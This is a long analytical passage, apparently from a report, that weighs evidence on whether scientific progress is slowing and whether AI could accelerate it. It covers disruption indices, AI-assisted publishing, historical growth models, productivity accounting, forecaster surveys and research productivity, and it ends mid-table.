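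In their reply, Park and colleagues repeat the analysis with an adjustment for papers that have no references. The score still falls by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They stress that the result is statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers, even a tiny trend would be significant. The size of the decline matters more, and 0.082 is less than a quarter of the fall they first reported for the physical sciences. The comparison is only rough, because the new estimate also adjusts for other changes in how scientists cite. But even by their own figures, most of the fall in the raw averages was not a fall in disruption.

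Patents have a similar problem, because the database that Park and colleagues used had no citations to patents issued before 1976. One patent issued in 1980 cites 13 older patents, all from 1958 to 1974, so it seemed to cite none. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, added the missing citations, and the average disruption score for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09. They attribute 88% of the reported decline in patents' disruption scores to the missing citations.

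The growth of publication may explain some of what remains. As the number of papers grows and their reference lists get longer, a later paper is more likely to cite both a work and its predecessors, as in the example where paper 1 gained a reference. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) call this citation inflation. After adjusting for it, they found that disruption may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

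*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. The critique's new title is more cautious, saying that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. VUB (2026), the critics' university in Brussels, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says the decline remains large. A modest decline since 1945 seems likely, but the original averages are too unreliable to use in a forecast.

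### The inventory of 105 studies

Park and colleagues also point to the many other studies that report a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the trend, and the large majority find that disruption has fallen. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the paper's five authors.

The team collected 1,587 works that cite at least one of four well-known papers on disruption and added others by hand. They included studies, whatever their results, that had original data on changes over time and either used an established disruption index or explicitly examined disruption. This left out most research on related subjects such as novelty and breakthroughs. Related measures can give a different picture. For example, Kelly and colleagues' text measure shows a wave of breakthrough patents after 1985.

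Many of the 105 studies apply the same index to the same few databases, so they aren't independent tests and can share the same errors. The inventory even lists Holst and colleagues' critique as evidence of decline, because their regressions still show a significant downward trend. Studies that don't use citations are more informative, because missing references can't explain their results. One found that the top firms in American industries had become less likely to lose their place to a rival, and others found declining disruption in car models, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. It's far from clear, though, that disruption in woodblock prints is closely related to the pace of science.

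Several studies conflict with the majority finding that disruption has declined. Petersen and colleagues found that the trend from 1995 to 2015 was no larger than noise once they adjusted for other factors. Wu and colleagues object that this period begins after the steepest decline and that the study left out papers with fewer than ten references. Macher and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive patents rose after 2008, especially in information technology. Disruption also rose in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research, which suggests that young or fast-changing fields can be exceptions.

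The average disruption score of papers has fallen, but the number of highly disruptive papers has hardly changed. Park and colleagues reported this in 2023, and a later study of 41 million papers found the same. In that study, the share of papers with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020.

Missing references could distort this result too, because a paper without references gets the top score and counts as highly disruptive. If the early counts include more of these errors than the later ones, the true number of highly disruptive papers has risen. When Macher and colleagues corrected the citations in patent data, they found that the number of highly disruptive patents had more than doubled since 1980.

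### Papers written with AI

AI has made paper counts harder to interpret because writing a paper now takes much less work. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) warn that leading journals and funding agencies may not be able to handle the increase in submissions.

If the number of papers doubled in two years, it would be growing about nine times as fast as the long-run rate that Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz estimated. Anyone who counted each paper as a discovery would conclude that science had sped up enormously. A limit on submissions would create the opposite problem, because it could slow the growth in papers even if science had not slowed.

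Castellacci and colleagues review evidence that scientists who use AI publish more. One study of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) found that output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background, with some of the largest gains among non-native English speakers. Another study, of 41.3 million papers, found that researchers who used AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because productive scientists are more likely to take up AI.

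The same study of 41.3 million papers found that AI use reduced the range of topics scientists studied by 4.6%, as they moved toward areas with plenty of data. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that the benefits to individual scientists are well established, but a speed-up of science as a whole is not.

Some of the extra papers add very little. A study described in GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) used trends from before 2023 to predict how many papers would use 36 large health datasets, then compared the predictions with the number published. The article describes a surge in formulaic, low-quality papers that may come from AI-assisted "paper mills", businesses that produce papers for sale. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of medical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every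 2,828 in 2023.

In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, the economist James Brand (2026) looked for signs of faster progress in the papers on arXiv, a preprint website. Brand analysed the site's records for the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of papers in its main AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other fields showed only a slight, recent acceleration. Authors who had posted before 2020 were putting their names on more papers. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, this increase disappeared, because teams had grown.

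Individual papers didn't contain more results either. The number of theorems was flat, both per paper and per 10,000 words. Brand also had AI models check 4,800 proofs, expecting to find fewer errors because mathematicians could now use AI to catch them before posting. The error rate had, if anything, risen in 2025. Some of the mistakes were in simple algebra, which suggests that many authors weren't using AI to check their work.

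Brand's results don't necessarily conflict with the gains of individual users. If 30% of scientists publish 40% more, the total rises by only 12%, which is easy to miss when spread over several years of normal growth. Much of the data also stops in 2025, before the faster progress in mathematics that METR found from about January 2026. And the number of theorems per paper doesn't measure their importance, since a proof of a famous conjecture counts the same as a routine lemma.

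### More papers without more breakthroughs

A field might publish 100,000 papers a year, of which 1,000 are highly disruptive, and decades later publish a million a year, of which 1,000 are still highly disruptive. The share would have fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but breakthroughs would arrive as often as before, so a falling average doesn't mean that discovery is ending. However, the field would be publishing ten times as many papers for each breakthrough, so a forecaster can't assume that AI will multiply breakthroughs just by multiplying papers.

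How AI could affect this number depends on why it stayed the same. Scientists may be able to absorb only a limited number of new ideas. A study of 90 million papers in the inventory found that the share of disruptive papers dropped from about 49% to 13% as fields grew, and that new papers in large fields rarely displaced established work. If limited attention is the cause, many more AI-written papers could make the problem worse, while AI that reads and checks papers could ease it. Another possibility is that most of the added papers were minor from the start, because universities reward scientists for publishing often. In that case, the record is weak evidence of what AI could achieve if people gave it harder problems.

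Neither explanation implies a fixed limit on breakthroughs. The number stayed stable while people did the research, but AI could change both the kind and amount of work that scientists attempt. Early evidence suggests that AI is changing the size of research teams, but the findings are mixed. *This Time Is Different* (2026), a study of 4.8 million papers, found that scientists using generative AI work in smaller teams, which have tended to produce more disruptive papers in the past. Brand found that teams on arXiv were getting larger.

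Important work by AI may also score low on the disruption index. The science writer Philip Ball points out that the 2021 paper on predicting protein structures with AI, which led to a Nobel Prize in 2024, would get a low score. Papers from 2026 won't have a full five-year score until 2031. By then, AI tools may have changed how scientists choose their references, which alone could raise or lower the scores.

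## Growth and productivity across the centuries

Counts of patents and papers measure what researchers produce, whether or not anyone uses it. Productivity figures measure how much more an economy produces with the same labor and equipment. Growth records also go back much further, because historians can very roughly estimate population and output thousands of years before the first patent office.

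### How economists calculate TFP

Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of inputs from the growth of output:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Using them as weights assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, the stock of machines and buildings by 4% and hours worked by 1%. If capital receives 35% of income and labour 65%, the extra capital accounts for 1.4 percentage points of growth and the extra labour for 0.65. The remaining 0.95 points are TFP growth, which is about the recent American rate.

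Because TFP is a remainder, errors in the other figures end up in it. If capital had really grown by 5%, TFP growth would be only 0.6%. TFP also falls in a recession, when factories stand idle, even though no knowledge has been lost. Some inventions also count as capital. Statisticians treat a faster computer as more equipment, so a firm that buys one may produce more without any rise in its TFP.

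TFP also leaves out benefits that have no price. A mathematical proof adds nothing to TFP until someone uses it to make a product, and a free encyclopedia adds almost nothing. A field of research could therefore speed up enormously and have no effect on TFP for years.

### The record

Economists have no figures for capital or hours worked for most of history, so they infer technology from population. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) reports that average living standards rose very little for thousands of years, even though technology improved and population grew greatly. In the usual Malthusian explanation, an advance such as a better plough made people richer for a while, but they then had more surviving children and income per person fell back.

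*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) turns this into a formula. If land is fixed and accounts for a third of production, income per person equals technology divided by the cube root of population. Technology that is 1% better can then support about 3% more people at the same income. In Kremer's population table, the population grew by 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE and by about 0.4% a year in the 18th century. By this formula, technology improved by roughly 0.01% a year in the first period and 0.13% in the second.

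The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
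| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

The world economy's fastest doubling ended around 1975. Much of the acceleration after 1900 came from a population boom and from poorer countries adopting technology that already existed. In the leading economies, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the 19th century, by Kremer's figures, and then stopped rising. Growth of 2% a year for 150 years has multiplied American income per person by almost 20.

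Productivity growth has been weaker than that steady 2% suggests. The economist Robert Gordon estimated in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that US TFP grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.0% in the decade to 2004, as firms adopted computers and the internet, then fell to 0.4% in the next decade.

### A formula that reached infinity

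The American historian Henry Adams extrapolated acceleration long before anyone had such figures. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he started from the rate at which coal extraction doubled and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. He later extended the law to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but the economic figures for 2025 were ordinary.

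Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois made a more precise forecast in 1960. They proposed that human populations grow faster as they get larger, because people can communicate and cooperate, whereas animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded. If a population's growth rate is proportional to its size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A population that doubles in 100 years, then in 50, then in 25, and so on, would complete infinitely many doublings within 200 years.

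They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958:

N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is population in billions and t is the year. The formula gives an infinite population when t is 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really expect this and wanted to draw attention to population growth.

For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, that is 64.1, and 179 divided by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people, about 8% below the actual population of 3.02 billion. For 2020, the time left is 6.87 years and the formula gives 26.6 billion, while the actual population was about 7.8 billion.

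The formula predicted world population well for three decades after its publication. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". For 1990 the formula gives 5.0 billion, against an actual 5.3 billion. But population growth had already slowed. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and averaged 1.8% in the 1980s, when the formula required about 2.4%. Anyone who checked only population size would have noticed the change a decade or two late.

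### Why more people meant more ideas, and why it stopped

Kremer gave an economic explanation for von Foerster's pattern. Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to population. Under Malthusian conditions, population grows in proportion to technology, so the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. The argument applies to the world rather than to individual countries, because ideas spread across borders.

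Kremer found that, across 37 periods going back a million years, population grew about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people. Among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people also made faster technological progress, which is hard to explain if technology simply improves with time.

Kremer also considered whether ideas could have led to further ideas without help from a growing population. To match the historical acceleration, this effect would have to be so strong that doubling the level of technology made technology grow eight times as fast. But technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, and its growth did not rise.

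The same model explains why the trend ended. Technological progress speeds up as population rises, but population can grow only so fast. Eventually technology outpaces population growth, and income per person starts to rise. Richer parents then have fewer children, probably because their time is worth more, they spend more on educating each child, and women can earn more outside the home. With eight billion people, Kremer's historical pattern implies population growth of about 4% a year, but the actual rate is around 1%.

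So von Foerster's curve failed because prosperity broke the link between output and births. Overcrowding and famine had little to do with it.

### Growth modes, random shocks and S-curves

Others have tried to forecast accelerating growth without relying on births. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and Hanson estimated that it would eventually double every 6.3 years in the industrial economy. Growth in each period is over a hundred times faster than in the one before. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to one to three weeks, and Hanson thought it could happen within a century. The abstract of a later version says the data only "weakly" suggest such a jump (Hanson).

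Two jumps are very little evidence for the size or date of a third. One of Hanson's methods for dating it gave 1976 and 1996, which had both passed when he revised the paper in 2000, and another gave 2067 and 2075. The model also forecast that the change from farming to industry would reach its midpoint in 2020, with growth halfway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.5% a year. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year.

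David Roodman, writing in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added randomness to the smooth curve. In his model, world output tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but random shocks such as plagues and wars push it up or down. He fitted the model to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and simulated thousands of possible futures. In half of them, output reached infinity by 2047, and the chance that it never would was about 1 in 10^69.

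That tiny number is valid only if the model is right, and Roodman's tests show where it isn't. He refitted the model using only the data available at each date and compared its prediction with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above 90% of the simulated paths, so the model underestimated the industrial revolution. The four most recent observations, all since 1990, were unusually low relative to its predictions. Roodman reads the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and he doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, output in the model exploded and then collapsed.

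The good fits of Kremer's, Hanson's and Roodman's models are also not independent, because all three rely heavily on the same population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their early figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of world output before 1800 are mostly population multiplied by a subsistence income, so using output instead of population adds little information. One modeller, commenting on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, concedes that with such bad data, elaborate mathematics may be no more informative than verbal debate.

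Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is about technologies rather than people. Fisher and Severini explain that Kurzweil expects each technology to follow an S-curve until a new one with a steeper curve replaces it, so the whole sequence grows exponentially. He traces this growth from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. An exponential doesn't reach infinity at any finite date, so the date of the merger depends on how much machine intelligence he thinks it requires.

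Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replies that the apparent exponential is the middle of one large S-curve. But S-curves are no more reliable for forecasting, judging by Modis's own record. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

### Buying researchers instead of raising them

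Alexander (2019), like Davidson, suggests in *1960* that AI could restart the old acceleration by turning money into researchers. Roodman uses a small example to show why investment in technology matters so much. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can then invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6. Tripling the first three inputs triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

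If technology stayed at 1, output would go from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth. Roodman's example also assumes that extra output leads to extra labour, which stopped being true when birth rates fell. AI would make it true again, and labour would grow much faster than it did through births. World population never grew by much more than 2% a year, and a child needs over 20 years to become a scientist, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the chips.

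The restored feedback loop would still have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the argument gives no date. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another growth explosion, but his date of 2047 comes from a curve fitted to economies in which people did the research.

The historical argument is therefore most useful against the claim that faster growth is impossible. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that growth has increased greatly before, and that 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out another increase. Davidson also lists the objection that growth of 30% a year is far outside anything yet observed.

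### AI as another electricity

Economists who expect slower change compare AI with earlier technologies that also spread through the whole economy. At first, factory owners who bought electric motors used one large motor to drive the shafts and belts that the steam engine had driven. The big productivity gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. Computers followed a similar course. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s.

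Reorganisation can make productivity fall at first. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Sales drop by 5% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops too, although the firm is building something valuable. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Weak early figures are therefore poor evidence that a technology has failed.

Gordon is more pessimistic, because he doubts that the gains will be large even after the wait. He argues that electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine transformed almost every part of life between 1870 and 1970, and that each could do so only once. Computers changed a narrower range of activities, mainly communication, entertainment and office work. An ageing population and slower gains in education hold growth back further. He expected American output per hour to grow by only about 1.2% a year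 up to 2040.

So far that looks too low. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that growth in output per hour averaged 1.94% a year in the five years to 2025, which is still ordinary by historical standards. Gordon's argument is also about how much people can gain from new products, and it doesn't settle how fast researchers could invent them if most of them were machines.

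The comparison with electricity works better for the economy than for research. A hospital or a building firm may take decades to reorganise, but an AI company can use its own systems as soon as they work. AI could therefore automate most research in some fields while national productivity barely rose.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts who worked at AI companies or on AI policy, and 38 superforecasters about American economic growth. Everyone gave an overall forecast and one for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and can shorten years of research to months or days. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth, averaged over five years.

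| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| GDP, 2025–2029, rapid AI | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| GDP, 2045–2049, rapid AI | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| TFP by 2050 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| TFP by 2050, rapid AI | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

In their overall forecasts, economists expect TFP growth to rise from 0.97% to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. They expect AI to have an effect similar to that of the late-1990s computer boom, which added about 0.65 points, but to take much longer. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly, and they often mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers.

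The rapid forecasts are more surprising because the median economist expects GDP to grow more slowly than the 4.1% average of 1951 to 1973, even if AI could do most research. The median TFP forecast of 2.5%, however, would exceed Gordon's figure for the best half-century on record. Every group's median is far below the 30% growth that Davidson considers possible.

These medians warrant some caution. Fewer than 150 of the 4,866 experts that Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. The website displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled answers toward past rates. Medians also don't show that some people expect explosive growth. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' combined forecasts put the chance of growth of 10% or more at about one in ten, and 10% was the highest value the analysis allowed.

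### Whether the dispute is about history

Fisher and Severini argue that those who expect AI to transform society ("transformationalists") and their opponents ("skeptics") disagree less about technical facts than about how to read history. In their view, three questions divide the camps: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether progress tends to accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate. They relied on the writings of prominent figures rather than a survey, so they could not measure how much each question matters.

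Karger and colleagues' survey allows a partial test. They attributed about 84% of the variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030 to each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% to disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3% to disagreement about how fast AI would improve. That supports Fisher and Severini, since economists who imagined the same AI still expected different growth.

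But the 0.3% is so small partly because these economists think AI progress matters little for growth by 2030. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their median growth forecasts were 2.6% for the moderate scenario and 3.3% for the rapid one, a difference of only 0.7 points. Raising the chance of the rapid scenario from 6.7% to 20%, and lowering that of the moderate one to match, therefore adds only about 0.1 points to expected growth. For someone who expects rapid AI progress to bring 30% growth, the same shift would add more than three points, so the speed of AI progress would be central to their forecast.

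Economists can also agree about history and still disagree about AI's effects. Two of them might agree on how long electricity took to spread but differ over the supply of power and chips, or over regulation. They could also disagree about the technology, because each scenario combines mental work with robotics, and two people could picture different machines under the same label. Still, many of the economists' written explanations relied on historical growth rates and slow past adoption, as Fisher and Severini would expect.

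Fisher and Severini are less convincing when they say that none of their three questions can be settled scientifically. Forecasting the automation of research requires only evidence of which research tasks AI can complete, which OpenAI and Anthropic now measure, and not a theory of intelligence. Such evidence may change opinions about AI without changing opinions about economic growth. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid AI progress was more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

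## How much each researcher achieves

In the early 21st century, the United States did about 23 times as much research as in the 1930s, but its productivity grew at little more than half the rate. This comparison comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which is the main evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. They measured how much growth each unit of research effort yields, both in individual technologies and in the whole economy.

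### More effort for the same growth

The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by skilled pay. It is larger than the headcount because the spending includes equipment and materials. A laboratory with 1,000 effective researchers that spends half its budget on equipment employs 500 people. A company's spending on computing power for AI research therefore also counts as research effort.

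Computer chips are the clearest case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of roughly 35% a year if it compounds continuously. That rate held from 1971 to 2014, while Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. If effort in 1971 is 1, the calculation is:

research productivity in 1971 = 35 / 1 = 35

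research productivity in 2014 = 35 / 18 = 1.9

A doubling that took 1,000 effective researchers two years in 1971 therefore took 18,000 of them two years in 2014. An 18-fold fall is slightly more than four halvings, so research productivity halved about every ten years over those 43 years.

Crops followed a similar pattern. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research effort on these crops grew by a factor of between 3 and more than 25 from 1969 to 2009, depending on the crop and on which research is included. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific articles or clinical trials on each disease. Years saved per article or trial fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3.

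Progress in a single technology may slow because researchers have moved on to something better, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at companies, which can switch to whatever is profitable. They compared research effort with growth in sales, employment, sales per worker and stock market value. Research productivity at listed American firms fell by around 10% a year on average. Researchers have since found declines in China and Germany using the same measures. But a firm can increase its sales by taking existing products into a larger market, and its sales can stall for reasons unrelated to its research.

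For the whole economy, research output is TFP growth. Research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while TFP growth fell by a factor of about 1.8, which together give the 41-fold fall in research productivity. *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, by the same four economists in MIT Sloan Management Review, puts the average decline at 5.3% a year. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant, because research productivity halves in that time. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, which is slightly too slow to offset a decline at that rate.

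The 13-year figure is an average over a period of fairly steady progress, not a fixed interval. If ideas get harder to find because people find the easier ones first, faster progress would use those up sooner.

### What counts as one idea

The result for chips depends on measuring progress in percentages. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues redid the calculation with the same data, but assumed that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They calculated that the yearly increase in transistors per chip was 1,155,546 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Dividing that by the 18-fold rise in effort gives a 64,197-fold increase in research productivity.

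Matt Clancy gives a less extreme example in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, written for the OECD. From 1980 to 2008, total American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields went from about 100 bushels to near 150, that increase shrank from 1.5% a year to 1%. Research productivity therefore fell by a third when measured by percentage growth in yields, but didn't change when measured by bushels added.

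Both units are valid, but a forecast has to use the same one throughout. Economic growth is a percentage, so predicting it requires research productivity in percentages too. Someone predicting how many useful discoveries AI researchers would make has less reason to accept an 18-fold decline.

Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips and crops in percentages but progress in medicine in years of life, a unit chosen because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years. If analysts always pick the unit in which past progress was steady, measured output is constant by design, and research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises. This is a good reason not to compare the size of the decline in medicine with the decline in chips, but it doesn't overturn the medical result. When Guzey and colleagues measured life expectancy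 in percentages, research productivity still fell 1.9-fold between 1975 and 2006. It rose, by a factor of 1.2, only when they assumed that each further year of life takes more ideas than the last.

Technology also advances through entirely new fields, which is a bigger problem for forecasting. Breeders of faster horses surely faced diminishing returns, but then engineers built cars. Bloom et al. accept that progress in any one area eventually slows, and think what matters is whether enough new areas appear to make up for it. Only the broad measures can help answer that. In medicine, the research effort needed to save a year of life rose even as researchers moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy. TFP covers every field, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to invention.

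Clancy reviewed other measures of science and technology and found few exceptions to the rule that constant percentage growth takes more and more effort. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in science went to discoveries published in the preceding 20 years, and the share is now closer to 50%. The number of celebrated physicists and biologists per head of population rose until about 1950 and has fallen since. The variety of phrases in the titles of a fixed sample of papers grew for most of the 20th century but has shrunk since 2005. Each measure has an obvious weakness (the Nobel committee may have a longer backlog of discoveries to honor), and none counts ideas directly. Clancy considers it well established that exponential progress takes increasing effort, but leaves open whether the cause lies in nature or in the institutions that fund and reward research.

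### New drugs per dollar

Drug development has one of the longest records of falling research productivity. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of around 80-fold. They called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

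Some of their explanations fit the idea that easy discoveries are running out. For example, old drugs stay on the market as cheap generics, so a new drug has to beat everything that came before it. Other explanations don't fit that idea, such as regulators demanding more evidence after each safety scandal and companies with plenty of money hiring more people than they needed. A 10% rise in the cost of a trial lowers the number of drugs per dollar even if chemists find promising molecules as easily as ever.

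The decline then stopped. In the drug series that Bloom and colleagues used, research productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. In a 2020 article, Scannell and his co-authors dated the turning point to about 2010. They attributed much of the improvement to better information, such as genetic evidence about which proteins to target, which helped companies avoid expensive failures. The US regulator approved 18 new drugs in 2007 and 50 in 2024. Spending also rose, so approvals per dollar grew less. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases and need smaller trials.

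Drug approvals per dollar rose between 2010 and 2019, after 60 years of decline. A forecaster who extended Eroom's law from its 2010 endpoint would have expected them to halve again over that period.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, proposed a reason for the decline that concerns people rather than nature. Each generation of researchers inherits more knowledge and has to learn more before adding anything new. Researchers can study longer, specialise more narrowly or work in larger teams, but each choice reduces what one person achieves.

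In a 2009 paper, Jones found all three trends among American inventors. Their age at first patent rose by 0.6 years per decade, the number of inventors per patent rose by 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to switch fields. In separate work on Nobel laureates and famous inventors, Jones found that those at the end of the 20th century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at its start. They didn't make up for the late start by being more productive afterward.

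A rough calculation suggests that this could explain a fall in output per researcher by a factor of about 2.4, which is substantial but far short of 41-fold. If a scientist used to do important work from 25 to 60 and now starts at 33, the productive career shrinks from 35 years to 27. Jones and two colleagues also found that the average team behind a paper in science and engineering grew from 1.9 to 3.5 authors over 45 years. The factor of 2.4 combines these two changes and assumes that the larger team achieves no more than the smaller one did.

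The trends could have other causes. Email makes large teams easier to run, and a crowded job market can delay a career. Fort and colleagues point out that Jones uses a model to connect age and team size to economic growth but doesn't test the connection in the data.

Another explanation is that as research expands, it draws in people less suited to it, so the average researcher achieves less even if ideas are no harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu, who argued this in 2024, expect such declines to be temporary.

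AI would relieve some of these causes more than others. Copies of a trained model need no schooling and are all equally able. If researchers achieve less because they have more to learn, or because the best candidates already work in research, AI could reverse part of the decline. But AI would face the same difficulty as people if the remaining discoveries are harder for anyone to make.

### More patents for each dollar

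Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag, Jack Liang, Peter Schott and Nikolas Zolas doubt that ideas have become scarcer. They used confidential Census Bureau records to build a panel of nearly all private nonfarm American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, and linked it to the firms' patents. They first found the same pattern in the panel as in Bloom and colleagues' data. Research spending roughly tripled after adjusting for inflation, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

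Fort and colleagues split the path from research to growth into two steps, from research to patents and from patents to growth. Among firms in the government's research surveys, patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, though those firms hold only about 60% of patents. Among firms listed on the stock market, the ratio fell. Earlier studies had relied heavily on listed firms and manufacturers, and manufacturers' share of patents dropped from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

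The two papers also adjust spending differently. Fort and colleagues correct for consumer prices, while Bloom and colleagues divide by skilled pay, which has risen faster than prices. Dividing Fort and colleagues' spending by skilled pay would make research effort grow more slowly and patents per unit of effort rise even more, so this difference can't explain why the papers disagree.

A second test compares each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10% tended to get about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, it tended to get nearly 5% more. The ratio of these percentages, which economists call an elasticity, rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Doubling research spending therefore went with about 20% more patents in the earlier period and about 39% more in the later one. So extra spending has become more effective, although a firm's patents still grow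 more slowly than its spending.

The third test is less favourable to their conclusion. Fort and colleagues estimated whether the average firm's patenting had declined after allowing for its research, using 18 combinations of measures. They found a clear decline in only two, but one of those was the most direct, which compares patent grants with research spending. They put more weight on citations and on breakthrough patents, which they identified with Kelly and colleagues' text measure. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then collapsed, but ended the period above their starting level.

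Fort and colleagues estimated how much of patenting firms' sales growth was associated with growth in their patents. The table gives their results in percentage points over five years. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Period | Total sales growth | Linked to patents | Linked to employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
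| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
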